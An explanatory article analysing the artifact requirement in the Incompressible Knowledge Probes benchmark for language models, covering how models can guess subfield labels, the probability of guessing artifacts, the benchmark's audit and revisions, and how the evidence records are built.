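# Requiring a Checkable Artifact in Factual-Recall Questions for Language Models

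## What the artifact requirement is and where it comes from

Large language models store a lot of information about the world in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers measure this with factual-recall questions, which a model must answer without web search or documents. Some of these questions ask for a category, such as the country a mountain is in or the field a scientist works in. Because there are few categories to choose from, a model that has no information about the mountain or the scientist can still guess correctly. The artifact requirement addresses this by requiring the model to also name something specific that a grader can check, such as a paper the scientist wrote.

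Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, explains the problem with the case of Dan Schatzberg, a computer scientist whose field is listed as computer architecture in OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work. A model that has never encountered the name can answer "computer architecture" because that is a popular field, and a grader who checks only the field will mark it right. A model that has learned the contents of all Schatzberg's papers would give the same answer, so the grader could not tell the two models apart. The grader can distinguish them if the question also requires the name of something from Schatzberg's career, such as TMO or EbbRT (two systems), Boston University, or Meta.

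### The question, piece by piece

Li's test, Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP), contains 345 questions about computer scientists, all built on one template. The template begins "In computer science, what is the research subfield of", followed by the person's name. It continues with an instruction to "name one paper, system, institution, or co-author associated with their work" and ends with "If you don't know who this person is, say so."

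The opening phrase distinguishes between researchers who share a name, such as a chemist and a computer scientist both called Wei Zhang. It also makes the answer easier to guess. Li sorts researchers into about 17 subfields, and the phrase limits the options to subfields of computer science, a much shorter list than the subfields of all the sciences.

The subfield is the category label, an answer from a short list of plausible options. The artifact is a specific, named paper, system, institution or co-author that is tied to the person and that a grader can check against a record. One artifact of any of these kinds is enough. This seems sensible, since a model may have learned where someone works but none of their paper titles, or may associate them only with a well-known piece of software.

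The final sentence explicitly invites a refusal, meaning an answer in which the model says that it does not know or declines to answer. The wording would otherwise somewhat imply that the model should recognise the person. If the model still gives a false paper title, it does so even though it was free to refuse.

The artifact requirement was added to the question template later. Li calls it "the load-bearing change", but the paper's table of example questions still has the older wording in its entry for the computer scientist Peter Druschel, which is only a request for a subfield. Li justifies the change with the Schatzberg example, an argument about the weak answers a model could give and still pass.

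Checking an artifact takes more setup than checking a label. For each researcher, Li assembled an evidence record (the paper calls it an "evidence bundle") of facts that count as true for that person: accepted subfields, recent institutions, named systems, publication venues, frequent co-authors and the titles of the most-cited papers. Most of these facts come from OpenAlex. A second language model, the judge, compares each answer with the record and assigns a verdict. Li used Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview as the judge. In Li's rubric, an answer earns full credit if it gives an accepted subfield and at least one other item that matches the record, and half credit if only the subfield matches.

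### What the questions are for

IKP grew out of an informal habit. For three years Li and a few peers asked each new model about USTC Hackergame, a yearly hacking contest run by a student Linux group at Li's university. In May 2024 the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o was right that the contest existed, but the challenge names it gave were made up. In February 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real titles from the 2023 contest, which Li could check against the official write-ups. The artifact requirement applies the same reasoning to people. Anyone could write a vague description of a hacking contest from its name, but they couldn't work out nineteen unusual Chinese challenge titles that way.

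The more ambitious formal version aims to estimate how many parameters (weights) a model has, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish. Li reasons that if a model can store only a limited number of bits per parameter, which published estimates put at about 2 to 4, then a model that stores F facts must have at least F divided by that limit in parameters. The number of facts a model can recall therefore gives a lower bound on its size.

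This works only for "incompressible" facts, which a model has to store because it cannot work them out. Li defines such a fact as an entity, an attribute and a value, where the model cannot derive the value from anything else it knows. Few facts meet that standard perfectly. A university's founding year, for example, is one of perhaps 500 plausible years, so it carries about 9 bits of information. A subfield label from a list of 17 carries at most about 4 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 17), and fewer if some subfields are much more common than others. A bare subfield label is therefore a poor example of the kind of fact IKP is supposed to count, whether or not a particular model guesses it.

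The benchmark has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each tier. They include the 345 researcher questions, 557 from Wikidata (the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia), 401 generated by GPT-5, and 97 manual or supplementary additions. Li sorted the questions by giving them to six "landmark" models of increasing capability. Each question belongs to the tier of the first landmark that answers it correctly, and the last tier contains the questions that none of the six answers correctly.

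| Tier | First landmark to answer correctly | Example | Researcher questions, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Capital of Norway | 0 |
| T2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 0 |
| T3 | Qwen 3 32B | Year of the Battle of Hastings | 35 |
| T4 | Qwen 3 235B | Subfield of Peter Druschel | 51 |
| T5 | Kimi K2.5 (about 1 trillion parameters) | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 100 |
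| T6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | Subfield of Jeffrey Helt | 59 |
| T7 | None | Country of Tadekho Hill | 100 |

A model's overall accuracy, A, is the unweighted average of its seven tier scores. Li measured A for 93 models whose parameter count, N, is public, and fitted the line A = α · log₁₀(N) + β. In the revised version of the paper, each tenfold increase in N adds about 15.9 percentage points to A. To estimate an undisclosed size, Li measures the model's accuracy and solves the equation for N.

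The easy tiers do little to distinguish strong models. In Li's results, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both score 98% or more on T1 and T2. On T5 they score 82% and 30%, and on T6 they score 58% and 10%. Researcher questions, which have the guessable label, make up 259 of the 600 questions (43%) in T5, T6 and T7, the tiers that do most to distinguish the strongest models. The researchers in T7 have perhaps 10 to 50 citations.

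Suppose a model has learned nothing about the researchers in the three hardest tiers but guesses one subfield in five correctly, and the judge grades only the label. The model gains 10 points on T5, about 6 on T6 and 10 on T7, which raises its seven-tier average by 3.7 points. On Li's fitted line, that increase makes the model look about 1.7 times as large as it is. The line would absorb much of this error if every model guessed equally often, because the models of known size would get the same bonus. But models differ enormously in how often they guess. Li found that when GPT-4.1 and its mini version failed to answer a question in these tiers correctly, they gave a wrong answer rather than a refusal 98–99% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude models, the average was 11%, so label-only grading would inflate their scores much less.

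Lucky guesses could also cause questions to be put in the wrong tier or dropped. If a small landmark correctly guesses an obscure researcher's subfield, the question lands in a tier that is too easy. If a larger landmark then gets the question wrong, it is removed, because Li drops any question that a weaker landmark gets right and a stronger one gets wrong. This rule removed about 15% of the candidates. Li attributes the pattern to ambiguous questions, but lucky guesses from a short list of labels would produce it too.

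### How far to trust the source

All of this rests on a single-author paper by Li, chief scientist at Pine AI, a startup that makes an AI assistant. Li posted the first version in April 2026, and it drew attention for its estimates of the size of closed models, especially 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Two outside readers, Benjamin and Lawrence, then reran the released code and found two serious problems. The code raised negative tier scores to zero although the paper's text ruled this out, and 131 of the 1,400 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, many of them because two researchers shared a name. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence thought the core idea was sound, but they took the drop as a sign that the estimates depend too heavily on choices of method, and they did not present the lower figure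 as the model's true size.

Li agreed with most of this. In a public reply from the account bojieli gmail com, Li wrote that an AI agent and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had generated the paper, code, dataset and website in about four days, as an experiment in directing agents. Nobody had reviewed the work before Li posted it, "knowing it was premature". Li also conceded that IKP could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

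In response to the audit, Li revised the paper to remove the penalty for wrong answers, cut the set to 1,311 questions by taking out shared names and ambiguous labels, and present the size estimates as wide ranges. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is about 4.7 trillion parameters, give or take a factor of three. An agent again did the planning, coding, experiments and writing, this time with Li directing and reviewing by voice. The public code repository for Pine AI's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) is still inconsistent, as its introductory documentation gives the penalty for a wrong answer as zero in one passage and a full point in another.

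The size estimates therefore deserve little weight, and any single number from the paper deserves some caution. The case for the artifact requirement is stronger because it does not depend on the fitted line, and the questions are public, so anyone can inspect the design or try it on other models. Others have begun to use the work. Stanford AIMS's *IKP*, an entry in the lab's catalogue of AI tests, includes answers from 170 models. The entry covers 1,400 questions, so it apparently includes the 89 that Li later removed. A follow-up test, *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), gives credit only for a specific fact that a model could not have guessed.

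The Schatzberg example doesn't show how large the requirement's effect is. The requirement is meant to remove points that a model gets without knowing anything about the person. How many it removes depends on how often models guess labels correctly, how much harder a matching artifact is to guess, and the half credit that a bare label still gets. The requirement can deny full credit to a model that knows a researcher's field but can't name a single matching artifact. Someone also has to build an accurate record for every person in the test and trust a judge to read it properly.

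## How a model can guess a label without knowing the person

A model that has never encountered a researcher can guess their subfield by picking the most common one or by using hints in the name or the question. The guess may also be marked correct because the grader accepts several answers for the same person. For IKP's researcher questions, common categories and generous grading probably matter most, because a name, though a strong clue to someone's nationality, is a very weak clue to whether they work on networks or databases.

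### The commonest category

According to Li, 62 of the 345 IKP researchers work in computer security and 60 in computer networking. Programming languages (43), distributed systems (42), operating systems (38) and computer architecture (32) come next, and eight other subfields have 6 to 11 researchers each. A model that always answers "computer security" therefore matches the main label on 62 of 345 questions, or 18%.

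| Strategy of a model that knows nothing about the researcher | Expected matches with the main label |
|---|---|
| Pick at random from the 14 subfields | 7% |
| Guess each subfield as often as it occurs in the set | 12% |
| Always answer "computer security" | 18% |
| Always name both security and networking | 35% |

A judge might not accept the answers in the last row, because under Li's rubric a response is also wrong if it names a subfield outside the accepted list.

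The uneven counts also reduce the information in the label. If the fourteen subfields were equally common, the label would carry about 3.8 bits. With the actual counts it carries about 3.3 bits, as if there were only ten equally common subfields.

A model that gives everyone the same answer can get at most 18% on the main label. Models don't have Li's counts, so their default guess may be a less common subfield. The share of security researchers may also differ between tiers. Landmark models that guessed "computer security" may have moved some of these researchers out of T7. Guesses still seem to earn some points on T7, where the median model scores about 8% and the best score 22–28%. Li attributes part of this to lucky or partly informed guesses.

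### Why machine-learning researchers are missing

A model that guesses "machine learning" for every unfamiliar computer scientist will nearly always be wrong on IKP, because Li excluded researchers whose main subfield is machine learning, deep learning or reinforcement learning. The same guess might be right fairly often on a random sample of computer scientists.

Li gives two reasons for excluding machine-learning researchers. In the theoretical part of the paper, Li says their field is "trivially predictable from venue co-occurrence", meaning that a model can infer it from the conferences and journals that appear alongside the name. In the description of the method, Li says these researchers' own work takes up a disproportionate share of the training text, which inflates accuracy because models really have learned about them.

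The first reason probably applies beyond machine learning. Li assigns each researcher's subfield based on the venues where they publish. For example, CRYPTO papers indicate computer security, and SIGCOMM papers indicate networking. A model that has often seen a name next to "SIGCOMM" could infer networking in the same way. The model must have encountered the name to do this, so it isn't a blind guess.

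Li's data somewhat support the second reason. In an audit of 20 researchers, every machine-learning researcher, including PhD students with fewer than 300 citations, had a recognition rate of at least 43% across models, while one little-cited systems researcher had a rate of zero. The audit is small, and it oddly includes machine-learning researchers such as Tri Dao, whom Li's filter should have removed.

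### Cues in the name

Soon after researchers began testing language models for facts, they noticed that names can give away answers. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, a test of fill-in-the-blank sentences about facts such as where a person was born. It reported that BERT-large, an early Google language model, held relational knowledge comparable to that in a database that software had extracted from text.

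Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, suspected that some of this was guesswork. They examined the smaller BERT-base's answers for the native language of several French-speaking actors. It correctly gave French for Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane. These answers fit the sound of the names, so the correct answer for Marais is weak evidence that the model had any information about him.

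To measure the effect, Poerner and colleagues deleted LAMA questions with helpful names in two steps:

1. They removed every question whose answer appears inside the name, such as the maker of the Apple Watch. This deleted 12% of all questions, and 81% of those about manufacturers.
2. For questions about people's languages, nationalities, and places of birth and death, they asked BERT which language, country or city each part of the name was common in. If the right answer was among BERT's top three for either the first name or the surname, they deleted the question. This removed 58% of the questions about native language and 56% of those about nationality.

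BERT-base's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first step and to 20.2% after the second. Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT that couldn't read the names, because they had replaced the letters of each name with a numerical representation of the entity, learned from Wikipedia. Its score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2% after the deletions, so BERT-base's drop is unlikely to have come simply from losing questions about better-known people and things. Later models that researchers had specially equipped with factual knowledge also lost points on the reduced test. For example, *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) lists a drop from 28.8% to 20.4% for CoLAKE on the larger part of LAMA.

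Guesses from names can also look like firm knowledge. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,209 facts that other researchers had treated as known to GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, because it completed them correctly. The researchers judged that 510 of these completions probably relied on shortcuts such as the sound of a name. They then gave GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models sentences about invented people to complete, and kept the answers that were among a model's top three for at least five rewordings of the sentence. For Llama 2 13B, they collected such answers for about 2,000 invented facts. Asking the same question in several ways is a poor check for guessing, because a model can make the same guess every time.

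All of these models are small and old by current standards. Newer models know far more, but they are also better at guessing facts about people from their names. In *Who Does This Name Remind You of?*, Inoshita (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini thousands of personal names and asked for each person's nationality from a list of 99. The model was right 75% of the time when it answered directly, and 81% of the time when it first recalled famous people with the same or a similar name and took the most common nationality among them. It couldn't have scored this well by always guessing the most common nationality in the set, because Inoshita capped the number of names per nationality so that none made up much more than 1% of the total. However, the model may have known some of the people in the set, and a prompt to recall people with "this exact name" would lead it to recall them.

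Models are less likely to know the people in voter records, since few voters are public figures. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o, on voters in Florida and North Carolina who had stated their own race. The models inferred race from names with up to 84.7% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for a standard statistical method that combines surnames with neighbourhoods.

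*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) predicts that such guesses should work less well where different groups use similar names, because the name then carries less information. Inoshita's results fit this prediction. GPT-4.1-mini often labelled Australians, Jamaicans and Canadians as American. When an English-language name could come from several countries, the model seems to have chosen the largest. This lowers its score on a test with equal numbers of people from each country, but would raise it on one where most people were American.

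Comparing real names with similar invented ones helps separate memory from inference. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) does this for public figures, and counts as memory only the additional matches with the person's record that a model produces when given the real name instead of an invented one. The comparison matters most for attributes that can be guessed from a name. The three models in that study gave the right gender for more than 99.9% of the public figures they recognised, but a first name is often enough to infer gender.

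None of this work is about guessing a computer scientist's subfield, where a name probably helps little. Name cues are more relevant to IKP's other questions. Some of the hardest ask which country a cape, lake or mountain is in, without requiring an artifact. For example, the word "Hill" in Tadekho Hill suggests an English-speaking country, and the answer, Canada, is one of a handful of obvious candidates.

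### Cues in the question

A model can guess an answer from the wording of a question, even without a name. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) gave BERT-large sentences with the name hidden, such as "[blank] was born in [blank]", and compared its guesses for the second blank with its answers when the name was visible. For more than half of the 41 types of fact they tested, the two sets of answers had a correlation above 0.6. The model was largely giving the answers that usually follow "was born in", with some adjustment for the person.

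This had worked well on LAMA because LAMA's answers are unevenly distributed too. On average, the most common answer to each type of question is correct for 22% of the questions, close to the 18% for computer security in IKP. BERT-large scored 30.4%, only about 8 points more than it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. Cao and colleagues then built a second test with the same types of fact, in which every answer occurred equally often. BERT-large still gave a few answers disproportionately often. Its five most frequent answers for each type made up 52% of its responses, although the five most common correct answers now covered only 8% of the questions. Its score fell to 16.5%. Part of the drop may have occurred because a test that gives rare answers the same weight as common ones probably also contains more obscure facts.

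Changing a prompt's wording can raise a model's score without drawing out more knowledge. When Cao and colleagues tested BERT-large on where people had worked, it answered 11% correctly with the prompt "x used to work in y" and 40% with "x was born in y", even though the second prompt is about birthplaces. The cities that BERT-large tends to put after "was born in" happened to resemble the correct workplaces in the test.

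These results come from a model that knew little about most of the people in the test. Current models know about many more people, so their answers should depend less on wording overall. But the harder tiers of IKP consist of people and places that most models don't know, and a current model may still rely mostly on wording for those questions.

Details that make a question clearer can also make it easier to guess, as with the opening "In computer science" in IKP's researcher questions. Li also added details to the Wikidata questions to identify the entity, such as the year of a painting or the region of a river. About 30% of the questions intended for T7 then turned out to be easy enough for T5. In some cases, the models may have already been able to recall the fact once the detail identified the entity. In others, the detail may have helped them guess. For example, dating a painting to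 1522 rules out every painter who wasn't alive that year. Dasanaike's voter study found a small effect of this kind, with accuracy reaching 86.7% when the models were also given details such as party registration.

### Categories that accept several answers

The 18% for "computer security" counts only each researcher's main subfield. Li's evidence records can also include up to three secondary subfields, and the judge accepts these as well as direct synonyms. Many researchers work in more than one area, so accepting only the main subfield would mark some correct answers wrong. But each additional label also makes a guess more likely to match.

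The effect could be large for subfields that overlap. Suppose the records listed distributed systems as a secondary subfield for every researcher in networking and operating systems. A model that always answered "distributed systems" would then be right for 140 of the 345 researchers, or 41%. The real figure is surely lower, since many networking researchers don't work on distributed systems, but the example shows how much accepting secondary subfields can raise the guess rate. Li does exclude researchers whose five most-cited papers fall into three or more unrelated subfields, which removes some of the people for whom almost any answer would be defensible.

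Broad categories help a guesser in a similar way, because they turn near misses into correct answers. In a companion study, *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026), Inoshita found that when language models got a nationality wrong, they still tended to get the region right. A model that mistakes a Korean name for a Japanese one, for example, still correctly places it in East Asia. With the method of recalling namesakes, GPT-4.1-mini was 82% accurate on 99 nationalities, 86% on 14 regions and 91% on six continents.

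A shorter list doesn't always help. When GPT-4.1-mini reasoned step by step about the name instead, it did slightly worse on regions (70%) than on nationalities (71%). Some categories also overlap so much that it's unclear what counts as a mistake. One of the model's most frequent errors in Inoshita's tests was labeling English people as British.

### Why models still guess when there are hundreds of options

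A founding year is much harder to guess than a subfield. If about 500 years are plausible and equally likely, a blind guess is right 0.2% of the time, compared with 18% for guessing "computer security" as the subfield. A model can often do better by narrowing the range. State Polytechnic of Indramayu, for example, sounds like a modern institution, and it dates from 2014. But even a model that narrows the range to 50 years will be right only 2% of the time.

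Models guess founding years even though they are unlikely to guess correctly. Li found that they answered 37–47% of founding-year questions wrong, compared with under 1% of questions about capitals. Li attributes this to models giving any plausible four-digit number when they don't refuse. Models know most capitals and rarely need to guess them, so the comparison is of limited use. Some of the wrong years may not be guesses either. Benjamin and Lawrence point out that there is evidence of teaching at Oxford in 1096, but the university received its royal charter in 1248, so a model could give a defensible date and still be marked wrong. Ambiguous dates are unlikely to explain this many errors, though.

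The number of options mainly affects how many guesses are right. If a fraction g of a model's guesses are right, then W wrong guesses come with about W × g / (1 − g) lucky ones. Suppose a model makes 40 wrong guesses on 100 questions. If the questions ask for a subfield and g is 18%, the model will also have about 9 lucky answers, which look the same as answers it knew. If they ask for a year and g is 0.2%, it will have about 0.08 lucky answers, or roughly one in every 1,250 questions, so almost all of its guesses will show up as errors.

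Like a guessed year, a guessed artifact such as a paper title or co-author should rarely match the record, because there are far more titles and co-authors than subfields. But a model that makes up founding years will probably make up paper titles too.

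## How much harder a matching artifact is to guess

It's easy to make up a paper title, but the title earns full credit only if it matches the evidence record and the subfield is right too. For a model that knows nothing about the researcher, the guess rate for full credit is therefore a product of two probabilities:

P(full credit) = P(label right) × P(artifact matches, given that the label is right)

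The chance that the artifact matches depends on whether the label is right, because a model usually chooses an artifact that fits the subfield it guessed. Suppose it answers "computer networking" and names a prolific networking researcher as the co-author. That name has some chance of being right if the person in the question works on networking, and almost none if they work on compilers. Multiplying the chance of a correct label by the overall chance of a matching artifact would therefore make full credit look harder to guess than it is.

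The best single label guess in IKP is right 18% of the time. If one in 36 of those correct guesses also came with a matching artifact, guessing would earn full credit 0.5% of the time. That figure is only illustrative, since Li reports no measured guess rate for artifacts. A correct label with no artifact still earns half credit.

### What a credited answer proves

Suppose a model knows 100 of the 1,000 researchers in a test, always earns credit for those, and guesses for the other 900. If the judge grades only the label, 18% of the guesses succeed. The model then gets credit for 262 answers, of which 162 are lucky guesses and only 38% reflect knowledge. If the judge also requires a matching artifact and the guess rate falls to 0.5%, only 4 or 5 guesses succeed, and 96% of the credited answers reflect knowledge.

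In general, if the model knows a share k of the people and the guess rate is g, the share of credited answers that reflect knowledge is k / (k + (1 − k) × g). It depends heavily on k:

| Share of people the model knows | g = 18% | g = 5% | g = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 38% | 69% | 96% |
| 2% | 10% | 29% | 80% |

Even a label-only question works fairly well when a model knows half the researchers. The artifact matters most for obscure researchers, and there it has to be very hard to guess. If a model knows only 2% of the researchers, the guess rate must be about 0.2% or lower for nine in ten credited answers to reflect knowledge.

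These figures are for a model that always guesses. A model that refuses on nine out of ten unfamiliar names has a guess rate of 1.8%, even if the judge grades only the label. If it knows 10% of the people, 86% of its credited answers reflect knowledge, so the artifact requirement changes little for a model that mostly refuses. It matters much more for a model like GPT-4.1, which almost never refuses.

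A tester could instead keep the label-only question and subtract the expected number of lucky answers. If a share c of the answers earns credit, the share the model knows is (c − g) / (1 − g). This turns the 26.2% above back into 10%, but only if the tester knows that g is exactly 18%. If g could be anywhere from 12% to 25%, the estimate ranges from 16% down to 2%. With the artifact, the estimate would stay between 9.5% and 10.4% for any g from 0.1% to 1%. Subtraction also can't identify which answers were lucky, and IKP requires this information to put questions in the right tiers.

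### Which artifacts are easy to guess

The second factor varies greatly between kinds of artifact. The percentages in this table are made up to show the effect, and only their rough order is meaningful. The last two columns assume an 18% chance of guessing the label and a model that knows 10% of the people.

| Artifact | Items in the record | Chance of a match, given the right label | Guess rate | Credited answers that reflect knowledge |
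|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named system | Varies | 0.2% | 0.04% | 99.7% |
| Co-author | 5 | 0.5% | 0.09% | 99% |
| Paper title | 5 | 1% | 0.2% | 98% |
| Institution | 1–2 | 5% | 0.9% | 93% |
| Conference | 5–6 | 70% | 12.6% | 47% |

A small system's name is nearly impossible to guess because it usually has no connection to the system's maker. Nothing about the name Dan Schatzberg or the field of computer architecture suggests "EbbRT". However, Li collected system names automatically by searching the titles of each researcher's ten most-cited papers for short capitalised words. This search could also pick up general terms such as "GPU" or "TCP", which would be much easier to guess.

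Co-authors are hard to guess because there are so many candidates, although a model can improve its chances by naming someone who publishes with many people. A complete paper title is even harder to guess, but Li also accepts a fragment that overlaps with a recorded title. A lenient judge might therefore accept an invented generic phrase such as "resource management in distributed systems".

Institutions are easier to guess because there are only so many well-known computer science departments, and a large company such as Google or Microsoft employs researchers in most subfields. A person's name also helps, though it's little help with the subfield. If a model infers from a name that someone is probably Chinese, Tsinghua University is a sensible guess. Naming a famous employer is therefore weaker evidence that a model knows someone than naming a small one. For Schatzberg, "Boston University"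 is better evidence than "Meta".

The question lets the model choose which kind of artifact to name, so the guess rate that matters is the rate for the accepted kind that is easiest to guess. Adding a very hard kind to the list does not lower that rate.

Li has some indirect evidence that made-up details rarely turn out to be true. GPT-4o's false answers about the Hackergame contest repeated the same five challenge names, including "Maze", "Calculator" and "Quantum Computing", for nine different years. These are names one would expect in a hacking contest, but the real ones include "Kitty Quiz" and "Grandma's Bedtime flag Story".

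Even in this contest, some names may be guessable. Li counts GPT-5.5's "Sign-In" as a real 2023 challenge but DeepSeek V4 Pro's "check-in problem" as a fabrication, although both could be translations of the same Chinese phrase. If contests often open with a warm-up of this kind, a model could guess the name without having any information about Hackergame.

Li also compared wrong answers across models on tiers T5 and T6. When two models from different companies both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer only about 2% of the time on average. If separately trained models rarely invent the same detail, an invented detail should rarely match the truth either. This evidence is weaker for artifacts because the comparison includes founding years and other short answers, and because two answers about a researcher can differ in wording even when they name the same subfield.

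### Longer records and longer answers

Li's evidence record holds roughly 15 to 20 items for each researcher, and each item gives a guesser another chance to match. If 1,000 people were equally plausible co-authors, a guess would match a record with one co-author 0.1% of the time and a record with five co-authors 0.5% of the time. Researchers with few papers may have shorter records, so their artifacts may be harder to guess.

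The number of artifacts in the answer matters more because the model controls it. Suppose a model lists ten artifacts, each with an independent 2% chance of matching. The chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. If the model also has an 18% chance of guessing the label, the guess rate is 3.3%. If it knows 10% of the people, only 77% of its credited answers reflect knowledge, compared with 97% if it lists a single artifact.

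A longer list of guesses is more likely to include a match, which is a good reason for the question to say "name one". But the rubric doesn't enforce this, since full credit requires "at least one matching evidence item" and the model may offer any number. An answer with one match and nine fabrications fits the description of full credit, but it also fits the description of a wrong answer, which includes stating specifics that are absent from the record. Grading only the first artifact would remove both this ambiguity and the advantage of a long list.

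Long answers may have helped some models. The outside audit of the paper's first version found that Anthropic's models received the full-credit verdict about 16 percentage points more often than was typical across companies. The auditors suspected that this was because Claude models tend to cite a lot of evidence. Citing more evidence could have produced more lucky matches, or it could have led Claude models to state facts more often that other models had learned but left out.

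### Conferences can count one guess twice

Li's rubric also accepts publication venues, which the question doesn't ask for. This weakness is more serious than the length of the record, because the subfield label comes from the venues.

A model might answer "operating systems, SOSP" for a researcher it has never encountered. SOSP, the Symposium on Operating Systems Principles, is a leading conference in that field. If the label is right, the record probably includes SOSP or its sister conference OSDI, because Li took the label from the venues in the record. The model has guessed only the subfield, but the rubric counts its answer as two pieces of evidence.

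If a guessed conference matched 70% of the time when the label was right, the guess rate would fall only from 18% to 12.6%. If the model knew 10% of the people, fewer than half of the credited answers would then reflect knowledge. A model that named both SOSP and OSDI would match even more often by guessing. As the chance of a match approaches 100%, the evidence added by the artifact approaches zero.

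The Schatzberg example has the same problem, because the accepted artifacts also include the conferences ASPLOS and ISCA (the International Symposium on Computer Architecture). A model that guesses "computer architecture" can add "ISCA" and would get full credit under the rubric.

This is a deduction from the published rubric, and it may rarely matter in practice. Li doesn't report how often models name a conference, and a model that follows the question closely wouldn't name one. But a model that tends to write long answers might well add that someone "has published at SIGCOMM".

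Some models that name the right conference will have seen it next to the researcher's name, but the judge can't distinguish them from models that inferred the conference from the subfield. The simplest solution is to leave venues out of the list of acceptable artifacts. A knowledgeable model could still earn full credit by naming an institution, system, co-author or paper.

### What the IKP results show

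Asking the same models about the same researchers with and without the request for an artifact would measure the requirement's effect directly. Li's paper calls the requirement "load-bearing" but reports no such test. It also doesn't report how many answers in each tier earned full credit and how many earned half. The model responses in Stanford AIMS's catalogue don't show this split either, because they are scored only as 1 or 0.

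The hardest tier, T7, should reveal the most about guessing. Li attributes its median score of about 8% partly to lucky guesses and partly to nine questions that are too easy for the tier. Between 25% and 64% of models answered each of these questions correctly, with the highest rate on one about the researcher Ivan Beschastnikh. Together, the nine questions add only about 1 to 3 percentage points to the average score on a 200-question tier, so they can't explain most of the median score.

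The individual scores suggest that guessing plays a large part:

| Model | T7 score | Wrong answers | Score as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 2% | 95% | 2% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 18% | 82% | 18% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 3% | 97% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 77% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 72% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 20% | 20% | 50% |

SmolLM2 is a family of very small models from Hugging Face, and each model's name includes its number of parameters. A likely explanation for the 360-million-parameter version's score on T7 is that its default guesses happen to suit the questions, while its siblings' guesses don't. It isn't credible that this model can recall nearly as many of these obscure facts as GPT-5.5, or six times as many as a sibling almost five times its size. On T5, where knowledge matters more, it scores 13% and GPT-5.5 scores 95%.

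Claude Fable 5's result is more impressive than its 20% score suggests, because it answered only about 40% of the questions. If it had guessed on all of those with the same success rate as SmolLM2 360M, it would have scored about 7%. Much of the remaining 13 points probably reflects knowledge, or at least well-informed guesses. By the same calculation, GPT-5.5 would be expected to score 17% from guessing alone, so its T7 score is weak evidence of what it knows.

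None of this isolates the effect of the artifact requirement, because half of the T7 questions come from Wikidata and don't ask for an artifact. Li's figures for the 36 researchers with fewer than 100 citations are a better indication. Models identified these researchers correctly 7% of the time on average. That figure includes lucky answers, so the average guess rate for these researchers, counting refusals, can't be above 7%. This is well below 18%, but the requirement may not be the reason, because models that guessed only the label would also score 7% if they attempted about two in five questions and refused the rest.

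### Whether the published scores apply the requirement

The tables in Li's revised paper raise a more basic doubt, because two of the results leave little room for half-credit answers. If a model never refuses, its score and wrong-answer rate add up to 100% only if every credited answer earned a full point, since each half-credit answer leaves a gap of half a point. Yet the two figures add up to 100% for SmolLM2 360M on T7 (18% and 82%) and for GPT-4.1 on T5 (82% and 18%). Allowing for rounding, at most about 2% of the questions in either case could have received half credit.

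The tables may count a right label without an artifact as fully correct, which would contradict the half credit described in the paper's text. This is more likely than another explanation, that these models almost always gave a matching artifact when they got the subfield right. That is plausible for GPT-4.1 on T5, but not for SmolLM2 360M on T7. Even if its success rate was the same on both halves of the tier, SmolLM2 would have had to name a real paper, system, employer, venue or co-author for nearly one in five of the most obscure researchers in the test.

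Some of the paper's sample answers also suggest this. Gemini 3 Flash gave Janick Edinger's subfield as distributed systems, with a focus on edge, pervasive and mobile computing. The paper marks this answer "CORRECT", though the printed version names no artifact. It also marks as correct a Llama 3.3 70B answer that gives only a subfield for Geoffrey Ye Li, a wireless communications researcher. Some sample answers were shortened for the paper, so the printed versions may be missing artifacts. But the visibly cut answers end in dots, and these two don't. Both answers may also date from before the artifact request was added to the question.

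Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 11% on T7 is also odd, because as a landmark model it should have answered none of these questions correctly. Some of that score could be random variation between runs. The final scoring may also have credited answers that the tier assignment had rejected, such as bare labels.

The calculations above support the artifact requirement as a design, but IKP's published scores may not reflect it. Examining the verdicts could settle much of this. If bare labels are mostly guesses, they should make up a growing share of the credited answers from T3 to T7, with the largest increase in models that rarely refuse. If the share stays flat, either guesses are less common than the Schatzberg example suggests, or models are also guessing matching artifacts.

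## Building the record and matching the answer to it

The judge checks an artifact against the evidence record, so a mistake in the record can make the score wrong. Li built most records automatically from two databases, OpenAlex and DBLP (a bibliography of computer science publications).

### From the databases to a verdict

Li first sampled researchers by citation count: 10–50 citations for T7, 50–500 for T6, 500–5,000 for T5, and 5,000–50,000 for T3 and T4. These ranges were only targets, because the landmark models determined the final tiers. The researchers who ended up in T7 had a median of 325 citations, which means many are less obscure than the target suggests.

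Next came the subfield label, which Li took from the dominant venue of each researcher's five most-cited papers.

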